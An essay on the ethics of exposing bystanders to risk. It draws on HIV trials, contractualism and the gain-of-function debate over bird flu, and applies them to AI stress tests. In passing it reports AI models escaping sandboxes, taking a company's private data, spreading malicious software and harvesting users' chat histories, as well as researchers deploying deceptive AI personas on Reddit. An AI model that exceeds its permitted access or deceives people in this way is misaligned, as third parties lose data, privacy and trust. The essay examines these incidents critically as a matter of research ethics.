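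*How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* (Eyal, 2019) goes further and supports giving participants' stable partners the right to refuse before the trial begins. Eyal argues that until it is settled what researchers owe to bystanders, they should adopt any measure that gives bystanders substantial protection, imposes little burden and wrongs nobody else. Early trials have few participants, so asking their partners is practical. If a partner would remain uninformed, Eyal would usually exclude the participant.

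Requiring a bystander's consent gives one person power over another's choices. Fernandez Lynch described deciding whether a known bystander at risk may stop someone from enrolling as one of the hardest situations in the field. Eyal replies that the participant usually loses little from being excluded, because many of these studies are risky for participants too and the chance of a cure is very small. That is a good reply for early HIV trials, but it would be much weaker if the study offered a dying patient the only promising drug.

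The participant may also have reasons to keep quiet. In Durban, South Africa, 20 young women with HIV joined a cure trial that included a pause in treatment. Dong, Ngcobo and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the women's partners and five relatives for *Impact of an analytical treatment interruption on partners and family members*. They couldn't interview more, partly because some of the women hadn't disclosed their HIV status or their place in the trial. If partners had to consent, a woman who had kept her HIV status secret would have to either reveal it, which can expose her to stigma, or stay out of the trial.

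Three of the five partners didn't have HIV, and all three knew the danger and accepted it. But one took PrEP irregularly after reading online that he could take it around the time of sex, and worry about infection led to quarrels with his girlfriend. Five men are too few to show what partners generally think, and they are probably more supportive than average, since Dong and colleagues could reach only men whose girlfriends had told them and referred them. Their accounts suggest that people who agree to a risk still need continuing help to avoid it.

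AI testers can also sometimes identify bystanders in advance. Testers who give a model open internet access for a coding exercise can guess that it may use GitHub, and a quick search would have shown Anthropic's contractor that a real company had nearly the same name as its fictional target. By Eyal's rule, testers should contact such companies, because sending an email takes little effort. If GitHub refused, the tester could block the site and run the rest of the exercise. Testers should usually respect a refusal when it is this easy to do so.

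### Whether a community can consent

Researchers can't identify most bystanders in advance. A participant in a challenge trial might infect anyone on a bus, and asking everyone who might be on it for consent would stop nearly all research. Steel points out that even a trial with no medical risk to outsiders can make it harder to park near the clinic. If bystanders had the same right to consent as participants, any of them could refuse for any reason and withdraw at any time. Suppose a trial puts 10,000 people at a tiny risk and each is 99.9% likely to agree. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

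Steel also argues that a universal right to refuse risks is impossible to respect. Driving to work slightly endangers pedestrians, and staying in your flat slightly increases the chance that the floor collapses onto your neighbour downstairs. You have to do one or the other, but if the pedestrians and the neighbour all had a veto, you might not be allowed to do either.

One solution is to ask the community to decide as a group. This idea is popular for field trials that release genetically modified insects, because people who live nearby can't opt out of being bitten. American rules require researchers to consult the community before some emergency studies on patients who can't consent, but the Food and Drug Administration expects researchers to consider what the community says and doesn't require them to follow it.

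A group decision can't fully replace individual consent. A town can vote on a speed limit, which settles how much danger drivers may impose on everyone, but it can't vote to enrol a resident in a drug trial. Risk to bystanders is more like the danger from traffic, so a fair vote could help to justify it. But a resident who falls ill because of a study may have voted against it, and telling them they had consented would be misleading. Herington made the similar point at the workshop that people disagree about risks and benefits, and that researchers can't leave out those who object without stopping the study.

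Another suggestion at the workshop was that a community might act like a relative who makes decisions for an unconscious patient. Fernandez Lynch doubted this, because the relative should consider the interests of one particular person, while a community meeting weighs the interests of many people and may decide to sacrifice some of them.

Steel accepts that communities have a right to set the rules they live under, but thinks that in a democracy they have already exercised that right. Elected governments regulate research, so researchers who follow the law already have the community's permission and don't need to seek it again at public meetings. He makes an exception for governments that plainly can't speak for the people affected, such as an authoritarian state at war with a minority. Even then, he would sometimes let researchers go ahead, much as doctors treat an unconscious patient who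 has no family. His example is research on cheap reflective coatings that keep houses cooler. Hardly anyone wants to suffer from the heat, so researchers can be fairly confident that the residents would agree.

### The community for a test on the internet

Even in medicine, it is hard to say who belongs to the community. Steel discusses a French trial of an antibiotic that gay men took to prevent sexually transmitted infections. Gay men who weren't in the trial had an interest in it, because it might affect how infections spread among them. But the trial might also have made bacteria more resistant to antibiotics, which would affect everyone in France. Steel finds no natural limit to the community and says the people potentially affected by research plausibly include nearly everyone alive and everyone yet to be born.

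Researchers running a challenge trial can at least start by consulting people in the surrounding city. But an AI model with internet access may reach a server in Brazil as easily as one nearby. The people at risk have no shared council, newspaper or meeting hall through which researchers could consult them, and many don't know AI stress tests exist.

Steel's answer, that a community can consent through democratic law, works less well for AI testing. British voters can permit AISI to endanger people in Britain, but they can't consent on behalf of a programmer in Brazil. Laws on AI testing are also new, whereas medical research has been regulated for decades. If a parliament has never discussed models escaping from sandboxes, it can hardly have agreed to that risk.

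Many legislatures have forbidden people to enter a computer system without the permission of whoever controls it. Approval from others, even a majority of internet users, is not enough. These laws don't make every test with a small chance of a break-in wrong, just as a law against running people over doesn't ban driving. But they give little support to the claim that society has already accepted break-ins as a consequence of testing.

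Consultation may still be worthwhile even if it can't produce consent. People who run public software registries could have told Anthropic that security firms automatically download and run new packages within minutes. That is how its model's malicious software reached 15 real systems. Steel thinks the main reason to engage communities is to make research work better. In his best example, Cambodia and Cameroon cancelled trials of an HIV prevention drug in the early 2000s after public controversy. The researchers had consulted people beforehand, but outsiders couldn't see that they had, and rumours spread that the drug contained HIV. The drug later proved highly effective. A laboratory that keeps its stress tests secret could face similar distrust after an accident.

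### The Zurich experiment

Some AI tests use bystanders as their subjects. In 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its users. Over several months the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. They presented some of the accounts as belonging to a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, they used a second model to infer the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to that user.

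The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI could be in a real setting. Users of the forum award a mark called a delta to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers counted the deltas. They told nobody on the forum beforehand, because people who knew about the experiment might have behaved differently. In their instructions to the model that profiled users, they falsely stated that the users had consented. After the moderators complained and the story spread, the researchers decided not to publish.

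On Walen's account, these users were subjects because there would have been no result without their reactions. The official American definition supports this, because it includes living people a researcher interacts with to gather information about them. Reddit users who only had to scroll past the comments were closer to bystanders.

A defender could say that the risk was minimal because people argue with strangers online every day, some of those strangers lie, and ethics boards sometimes approve studies that deceive people. But a workshop speaker described a similar experiment from before chatbots, in which a professor wrote to 200 restaurants falsely claiming that a diner had got food poisoning, to see how the managers would respond. The letters put people's jobs at risk, so even a study conducted entirely by post can do real harm. Pretending to be a rape survivor might also hurt a real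 survivor who replies.

The case against the experiment doesn't depend on the size of the risk, which may have been small for most users. Unusually, the community was easy to identify and had already refused consent through its rule against undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers went ahead anyway. They could have asked volunteers to read AI-written replies to old posts instead, as OpenAI has done with posts from the same forum.

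### When a stress test uses outsiders

One way to tell whether a test uses outsiders as subjects or only endangers them is to ask whether it would work without them. The Zurich experiment would have had no results without its outsiders, whereas OpenAI's July test would have gone better without Hugging Face. Hugging Face was therefore a bystander rather than a subject, even though OpenAI had strong warnings by then that its models might get out, and ignoring such warnings is reckless.

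When a test deliberately gives a model internet access, the people it affects can be bystanders or research subjects. If the model only needs to look up software manuals, the tester is using public web pages as their owners intended, and the people behind other websites are bystanders. But if the tester wants to find out whether the model can talk a real programmer into accepting malicious code, the programmer's reaction is the result, and the tester needs the programmer's consent, just as the Zurich researchers needed it from Reddit users.

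A tester who uses a real company as bait, just to see whether the model would attack it, needs the company's consent too. A convincing imitation would usually serve the same purpose, since the test depends on the model believing the target is real.

If a test requires a real target, the tester can look for one that agrees to be tested. Many companies already invite outside hackers to search their systems for flaws, under rules about what the hackers may touch. A company could make a similar agreement with an AI laboratory. Its permission would cover its own machines but not its customers' private messages. The 433 users in the notes of Anthropic's model would have had good reason to object if their service had volunteered their data. The company could avoid this problem by offering the laboratory a working copy of its service with invented customers.

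People who are used in a test can be harmed less than people who are only endangered by one. Most of the Reddit users lost little more than some time and trust, while OpenAI's agents took Hugging Face's private data and its staff lost days of work. Walen's argument requires consent from the Reddit users but may not require it from Hugging Face, which was harmed more. A tester who doesn't need a bystander's consent can still be wrong to impose the risk.

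## Whether the risk is fair to each bystander

A risk can be unfair to the person who bears it even if the total benefit is large and nobody needed that person's consent. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak in a chemical factory that only one repairman can stop. If the managers send him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas outdoors instead, he is safe, but each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 instead of 10. Hansson uses the case to question the practice of adding up expected harm, and thinks a rational manager might still refuse to put so much of the danger on one person. Many people would disagree, since sparing him means ten expected deaths, but even they would probably agree that it matters how a risk is divided.

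### Between a veto and a sacrifice

As Steel argued, ordinary life would stop if everyone could veto any risk from other people. But if people had no claim against such risks, a large enough benefit to others could justify sacrificing anyone.

The obvious compromise is to give people a right only against risks above some threshold, say one in a million. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that such a threshold is hard to justify within the tradition of individual rights he was defending. In that tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so it is hard to explain why some probabilities of harm are too small to count. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds serious practical problems both with thresholds and with the alternative of letting people impose risks if they compensate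 for them.

### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what can override it. A benefit to society isn't enough, because that would let some people exploit others. Requiring that the benefit to each person outweigh the risk to them would be too strict, because a stranger's car journey puts you at risk without benefiting you.

Imposing a risk on someone can be fair as part of an exchange. You may drive and endanger me because I may drive and endanger you, and we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. People also exchange different risks. Hansson imagines two factories, each releasing a slightly harmful chemical. You live near the first and use only the second one's product, while someone who lives near the second uses only the first one's product. You both benefit overall, though neither of you benefits from the factory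 next door.

That still leaves room for injustice. One class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than outside society, while everyone else does very well. Hansson therefore adds fairness to the final rule, under which a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair arrangement for sharing risks that leaves the person exposed better off. A tester would have to explain both why the risk is worth taking and why this particular firm may be exposed to it.

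### Whether a small firm gains from stress tests

Drivers put each other at roughly equal risk, but a small firm doesn't run hacking tests that might break into OpenAI. If stress testing benefits the firm, it must be by making the firm safer from criminals.

The risk could well be fair to each bystander. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI systems undergoing stress tests break into 20 of the world's 10 million online firms each year, at a cost of $2 million per firm. The average firm's expected loss is $4 a year. If what testers learn reduces each firm's yearly chance of an equally costly criminal break-in by 1 in 100,000, the average firm's expected loss from crime falls by $20 a year, so its owner would have little reason to object to the tests.

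But the risk isn't spread evenly. The 2026 incidents involved Hugging Face, GitHub and the public registry of Python software, all places where programmers share their work. A model doing a coding task has an obvious reason to go to such sites, so the same few services, and the volunteers who maintain software on them, are likely to face the danger repeatedly. If models attack one service 100 times as often as the average firm, its expected loss is $400 a year. It would have to gain 20 times as much protection as the average firm to break even. It might, because criminals also like popular targets, but a tester shouldn't assume that it will. Adding up benefits and harms across all firms would hide this problem, because the total benefit in the example is five times the total harm.

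Who gains also depends on what testers do with their results. Łuków (2022), in *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research*, argues that knowledge from research can benefit everyone, because one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. But somebody has to decide to share it, and corporate secrecy hinders sharing. If a laboratory uses its findings only to launch its own model sooner, the bystander firm has borne a risk mainly for the laboratory's profit. The firm gets a fairer deal if the laboratory reports the flaws its models find and warns defenders about new methods of attack. Some findings would help criminals if published, so the laboratory may have to share them privately, but the recipients should include the services its tests are most likely to endanger.

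### Justification to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gives individual objections a more exact role. It holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of general rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so they can't add their complaints together. Rejecting a rule because it burdens you is also unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

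*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him is wrong, however many people are uncomfortable, because his objection to dying is far stronger than any one person's objection to discomfort. An objection counts only if anyone in the same position would have good reason to make it, so one unusually nervous website owner couldn't block all AI testing.

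When an act only creates a risk, nobody knows in advance who will be in Bob's position, and contractualists disagree about how to judge such acts. *Ex ante* contractualists judge by each person's prospects beforehand, so a small chance of a serious harm gives you only a small complaint. *Ex post* contractualists judge by outcomes. If somebody will foreseeably suffer the harm, that person's complaint counts in full, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

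*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) examines a choice between two vaccines that the philosopher Johann Frick uses to defend judging by prospects. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99, compared with 8 for the first. Judging by prospects therefore favours the second vaccine.

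But about 1,000 children would die, and each would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Judging by outcomes therefore favours the first vaccine. This is hard to accept because a doctor treating only one child would choose the second, and it would be odd if having a million children in the same position made that choice wrong. Scanlon at first judged by outcomes but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's paper.

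### One person or a million

Suppose you can either save one known person from certain death or protect a million strangers, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths you prevent is one in both cases. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the strangers would die without protection is (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance that two or more would die is about 26%.

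If we judge each person's claim by their prospects, the known person's claim is a million times stronger than any stranger's, so you should save that person. You could tell each stranger that the risk you left them with is far smaller than the one they face on the roads every year, and most people would accept that, but you would have no comparable justification to give the known person if you didn't save them.

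The choice is much closer when judged by outcomes, since a stranger who died would lose just as much as the known person. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1 in *n*, which would include this case. But he also describes a foreseeable harm as one that is nearly certain to happen to somebody, and the 63% chance of a death among the strangers is well short of that. Rüger suggests taking account of how likely the deaths are, in which case the known person would still have a slightly better claim.

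Most hacking tests are more like the strangers' case, because they put a very small risk on each of many firms. No firm has much of a complaint about its prospects if the testers have taken the available precautions. If we judge by outcomes instead, the answer depends on how much testing we count, since one run is unlikely to harm anyone, but a large enough programme will almost certainly harm someone. A laboratory could make any programme look harmless by judging each run separately, so it makes more sense to judge the programme as a whole.

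Judging by prospects also has the awkward consequence that whether a bystander should be saved can depend on whether testers know who is in danger. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where the cracking glass will permanently disfigure the hostages. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. If disfigurement makes a life 5% worse, letting the villain shoot at the weak box gives all 26 better prospects. Rüger doesn't see how hiding the victim's identity could make it right to let her die.

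Testers can be in a similar position. Before anyone searched for the name of the fictional company in Anthropic's exercise, the risk could have fallen on almost any firm, but a search would have shown that one real company was in much greater danger than the others. If ignorance made the test easier to justify, testers would have a reason not to look. Frick's defence of acting in ignorance applies when finding the victims would be very expensive, but a web search costs almost nothing. The real company should therefore count as a known victim at high risk, whether or not the testers had looked it up.

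### Whether compensation makes a risk acceptable

Nozick asked whether compensating people makes it permissible to put them at risk without their consent. He defined full compensation as an amount that leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. A firm that spends $150,000 cleaning up after a break-in and loses $50,000 in sales would need $200,000, plus compensation for the staff who worked through the weekend.

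Compensating people before a harm is very different from compensating them afterward. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people live under such paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts. Jeb loses an arm to a piece of debris. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. Airlines could pay that sum to each victim, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and nothing after an injury. The expected cost to the airlines is $5 million either way, so each person's prospects are worth the same. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he had lost his arm, that the 50 cents was all he was owed.

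Endörfer takes this as an argument for judging by outcomes. Jeb's injury then counts in full, so the airlines may fly over him only if they compensate victims for most or all of their loss. This makes judging by outcomes less strict than it first appears, because flying is permissible if the airlines pay that compensation.

People who judge by prospects can reply that most of us would rather have the promise of $500,000 after an accident than 50 cents now, because we dislike large losses. Endörfer answers that a bigger payment in advance would change our minds. Perhaps it would, but a firm that has never heard of an AI test hasn't accepted any payment in advance, so it still has a claim after the break-in.

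Harmed bystanders have a moral case for compensation even if the tester did nothing wrong. A laboratory that took every reasonable precaution still chose to run the test and expected to gain from it, while a firm harmed by the test did neither. If the firm has to cover its own losses, it is subsidising the laboratory's research. Whether the law should force the laboratory to pay is a separate question.

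By Nozick's definition, the technical help that Anthropic and others offered in 2026 fully compensates the victims only if it covers everything they lost. Victims also have to know about the harm before they can claim anything, so a promise to compensate does little good unless the tester also looks for victims and tells them.

### What money cannot mend

No payment can compensate someone for their own death. Endörfer would forbid an activity that is nearly certain to kill somebody unless forbidding it would lead to more deaths or comparable harms. Ambulances, for example, may speed because doing so saves more people than it kills. A stress test that endangered hospital patients would need the same kind of justification, and launching a product sooner wouldn't provide it.

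Stolen secrets are another example. Anthropic's model collected the chat histories of a service's users, and paying those users can't make their conversations private again. The laboratory can delete its copies and check whether anyone else obtained the data. If nobody did, deleting the copies repairs much of the damage. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that when people can repair a harm but not fully compensate for it, it is wrong to risk more of that harm than anyone could realistically repair. By this principle, a laboratory that could help only 15 companies remove malicious software shouldn't run a test that might spread it to 100,000.

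People may also dread an injury even when they are sure of full compensation, as Nozick pointed out. Compensating those who are eventually injured does nothing for everyone else who worried.

A tester also can't make recklessness acceptable by paying for the harm. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets you point a revolver at a stranger's legs, with five of its six chambers loaded, as long as you pay for any injury. Anyone could reasonably reject that rule because of the contempt it shows for the stranger, however generous the payment. OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking test on July 7 was far less bad, since the company had at least tried to fix the sandbox. But paying all of Hugging Face's costs wouldn't have made the decision reasonable.

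### Tiny risks to a great many people

Judging by prospects works badly when a tiny risk falls on a huge number of people. Suppose the choice were between one known person and a billion strangers, instead of a million. About 1,000 strangers would die, but no stranger's complaint would be any stronger than before, so on this view you should still save the known person. Frick accepts that this goes too far. In his example, a mine's owners can either rescue one trapped miner or make the mine safer, reducing each future miner's risk of death from 3% to 1%. With 100 future miners, he would rescue the trapped man, even though making the mine safer would prevent two expected deaths. With 1,000, it would prevent 20, and Frick agrees that at some number the total must count.

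The problem also affects precautions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a field where 100 people are working and one unexploded mine is certain to injure one of them. A rescuer can disarm the mine but will certainly catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each worker has a 1% chance of the injury, so each worker's complaint is only a tenth as strong as the rescuer's. Judging by prospects, the rescuer is permitted to leave the mine alone. The same reasoning could wrongly permit an engineer to leave a sandbox unfixed, because losing a weekend to the repair could give the engineer a stronger complaint than any one of the thousands of firms it would protect.

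Judging by outcomes avoids these results but forbids too much, because almost any activity on a large enough scale will eventually kill somebody. Compensation helps when the harm is a broken website, but not when it is a death. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2012) concludes that many contractualist principles amount to adding up harms and benefits, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to everyday risks.

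Fried's objection is powerful against contractualism as a complete theory of risk, but weaker if fairness to each person is one condition among several. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, takes roughly this position, concluding that judging by prospects may not provide a whole ethics of risk but does identify considerations that any such ethics needs. A tester could limit the total expected harm and also refuse to put a large share of it on one firm. With only the first rule, a single firm could bear all of a small total, while the second rule alone would allow enormous total harm if it were spread across enough firms.

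### A benefit for everyone

Hansson's condition is easy to satisfy if testers may describe the benefit however they like. Jeb gets nothing from air travel, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he benefits from living in a society where people are free to pursue their own goals, even when this puts others at slight risk. If benefits this general count, almost any risk could meet the condition, because a laboratory could tell even the owner of a ruined business that everyone benefits from technological progress.

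Defenders of research on children have stretched the idea of benefit in a similar way. Some argue that a child who gives blood for a study gains a moral education. In *Does benefit justify research with children?*, Binik (2017) objects that babies can't learn such a lesson. She also cites the criticism that a benefit can justify a risk only if there is a significant likelihood that the child will receive it.

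Testers should meet the same requirement. They should be able to name the benefit, explain how it will reach the firms at risk, and give some reason to think it probably will. "Safer AI" is too vague. A more convincing benefit would be that the model finds flaws in widely used software that those firms also use, and the software's makers repair them.

The benefit should also come from the risky part of the practice. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would achieve a similar benefit. If a sealed test would protect the firm nearly as well, the benefits of testing don't give that firm a reason to accept the open connection.

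## The view that some tests should not be run at all

All the rules so far depend on having some idea of how bad a test could get. Without one, a tester can't compare harm with benefit, work out each bystander's prospects or promise to pay for the damage. For a few experiments, nobody can estimate an upper limit on the harm. If a laboratory virus escaped and spread, it might kill a handful of people or more than a billion. Some people would therefore refuse to run such experiments, however valuable the knowledge.

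### The case for refusing

Nobody could undo a pandemic started by a test, whereas a company can replace stolen passwords and rebuild its servers at the tester's expense. Many of the people killed would be in countries that had no say in the experiment. Researchers also can't make such an experiment safe by trial and error, because the first error could start a pandemic.

Someone who accepts the near-zero standard can agree with all of this and still allow the experiment once researchers have shown that the risk is tiny. Supporters of a ban argue that when the stakes are this high, nobody can show that the risk is tiny enough.

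The philosopher Huw Price defends part of this view in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors follow the same principle when they treat many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that threatened the human species.

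This is a good argument for investigating a danger and for placing the burden of proof on those who dismiss it. It supports a ban only if nobody can meet that burden. There is some reason to doubt that anyone can, because organisations can badly misjudge the risk of rare disasters. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

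### The ferret experiments

The longest dispute over such a ban concerns bird flu. By the early 2000s the H5N1 virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, wanted to know whether that could change. In 2011 both had versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. They hoped to find genetic warning signs that health officials could look for in wild viruses, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

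Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". An American government advisory board at first wanted the papers published without their methods, but later approved revised versions in full, which appeared in 2012. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but they didn't end the pause until a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

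### Two estimates of the same risk

Epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and health-security specialist Thomas Inglesby tried to quantify the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They started from the accident record of American laboratories licensed to handle dangerous pathogens. Workers in high-containment laboratories had caught four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

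Simple outbreak models gave a 5% to 60% chance that a laboratory worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic. Multiplying that by the 0.2% chance of such an infection in a laboratory each year gives a yearly pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory.

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. In a population of about 7 billion, a pandemic that infected the same share of people would kill between 17 million and 1.6 billion. Multiplying those figures by the chance of a pandemic gives about 1,700 to 1.6 million expected deaths for every year that one laboratory does this work.

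They offered the calculation as an illustration and listed ways it could be wrong. Laboratories doing this work may be safer than average, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, so the true accident rate could be higher, and some countries have weaker rules than the United States.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that these figures did not account for the precautions in his Rotterdam laboratory. He started from the same accident record, but his estimate was about 40 million times lower.

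| Step | 2014 estimate | 2015 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an infected worker | 1 in 500 | under 1 in 7,000, for ten workers |
| Airtight cabinets, training and similar precautions | no adjustment | divide by 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | no adjustment | divide by about 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | no adjustment | divide by 5 |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60%, before the steps below |
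| Treated workers shed less virus | no adjustment | divide by 100 |
| Quarantine of exposed workers | no adjustment | divide by 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | no adjustment | divide by 2 |
| Yearly chance of an outbreak from one laboratory | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | under 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier called this risk negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. In a third estimate, Klotz (2015) calculated about 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year in one example.

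### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from the accident record. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so Fouchier replaced the four infections with "less than one". Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected that seeing no viral infections doesn't show the rate is as low as he assumed. By the rule of three, no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, not far below the original 0.2%. They also pointed to viral infections from secure laboratories in other countries, including China, Singapore and Russia.

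The precautions account for a larger part. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that they should lower the risk estimate, but called the factor of 10 for cabinets and training arbitrary. They argued that the original accident rate already included many vaccinated and promptly treated workers, so Fouchier was counting the benefit of vaccines and drugs twice. They also thought that vaccination and drugs together would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if somebody noticed the infection soon enough.

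Their best evidence came from three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014. In each, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or didn't know what it contained. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff don't protect someone in another building who doesn't know the virus is there.

Fouchier's laboratory may well have been much safer than average. But he multiplied the effects of the precautions together as if one mistake couldn't defeat several of them. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone takes live virus out by mistake, and a 1 in 20 chance that this starts an outbreak, that route alone gives a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million, nearly 17,000 times his estimate of the total risk.

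The upper end of the 2014 estimate is doubtful too. It combines the deadliness of wild bird flu with the spread of an ordinary pandemic, and nobody knows whether the ferret viruses would have both traits in people. Fouchier thought it unlikely, since the viruses had adapted to ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if we can learn so little about people from the viruses, they are also a poor guide to which wild viruses are dangerous. Defenders of the research argued that anyone who doubts the benefits for that reason must doubt the risks too.

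Doubt about whether ferret results apply to people reduces the experiments' expected benefit more than their risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that a quarter of ferret experiments produce a virus that is dangerous to people. The risk is then a quarter of their original figure, which is still very high. But health officials who relied on the experiments for warnings would respond to the wrong virus at least three times out of four.

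### Whether safer research would give most of the benefit

A ban does less harm if other research can do the same job. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appeal to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. The code requires an experiment to yield results for the good of society that no other method could provide. It covers people who take part in research, but Lipsitch and Galvani argue that its principle applies even more strongly to research that endangers the whole public.

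They estimated that ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection, based on a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ is about 18%). They described safer ways to study how flu adapts to people, such as computer models, experiments on single viral proteins that can't infect anyone, and work with seasonal strains to which many people are already immune.

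Lipsitch and Galvani thought researchers would often learn more from these methods, because the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes. A change that makes one strain dangerous may do nothing in another, so testing many variants of harmless parts is more useful than building a few complete dangerous viruses. They also doubted that a list of dangerous mutations would give much warning. Between 2008 and 2013, most genetic sequences of H5N1 from birds were more than eight months old when they became public.

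The strongest argument for the ferret experiments is that nothing else could have proved that a few mutations were enough to let H5N1 spread between mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this, but they saw no sign that the proof had changed how governments prepared for bird flu. Several countries had already been stockpiling vaccines.

Under the American funding rules of the time, funders had to consider whether a safer experiment could answer the same scientific question. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticises a later version of this test for ignoring that different experiments can promote the same values. A flu vaccine that worked against every strain would not show whether H5N1 could become transmissible, but it would protect people from H5N1, so it counts as an alternative if the aim is to protect people.

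None of this amounts to an absolute ban. If only a dangerous experiment could lead to a vaccine during a deadly pandemic, the argument from safer alternatives would no longer apply. Lipsitch and his co-authors wanted the experiments stopped until independent experts had assessed the risk, and they expected the assessment to go against the experiments.

### A scale instead of a line

The US National Institutes of Health commissioned the bioethicist Michael Selgelid to propose a way of deciding such cases. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, Selgelid (2016) uses eight considerations to place each experiment on a scale, and rejects a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable ones.

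An experiment does better on Selgelid's scale if it addresses an important question, if its expected benefits outweigh its risks, and if no safer research would do as well. It also does better if people could manage any harm it caused, and if the risks don't fall mainly on people who are unlikely to benefit or to receive compensation. Decisions should rest on good evidence and reflect the public's values, including how much risk citizens want to take. Acceptance in other countries also counts, because a pandemic would cross borders.

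On this scale the ferret experiments score well on the importance of the question but poorly on the manageability of the harm, since no one has ever stopped a readily transmissible flu virus once it was widespread. Selgelid holds that the more valuable an experiment is, the more willing we should be to accept risks that may be unmanageable, which a supporter of a ban would deny.

The scale works well for comparing proposals, but it doesn't set a point beyond which a funder should refuse. Two committees could agree on all eight considerations and still disagree about whether to fund the experiment. A researcher who badly wants to go ahead can also dispute how much weight each consideration should get. A ban leaves less room for argument, as long as everyone can tell what it covers.

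### American policy since 2014

The United States has tried both a funding pause and case-by-case review for dangerous virus experiments. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. Researchers could still study the viruses as they occur in nature. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a framework for deciding which such experiments to fund, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

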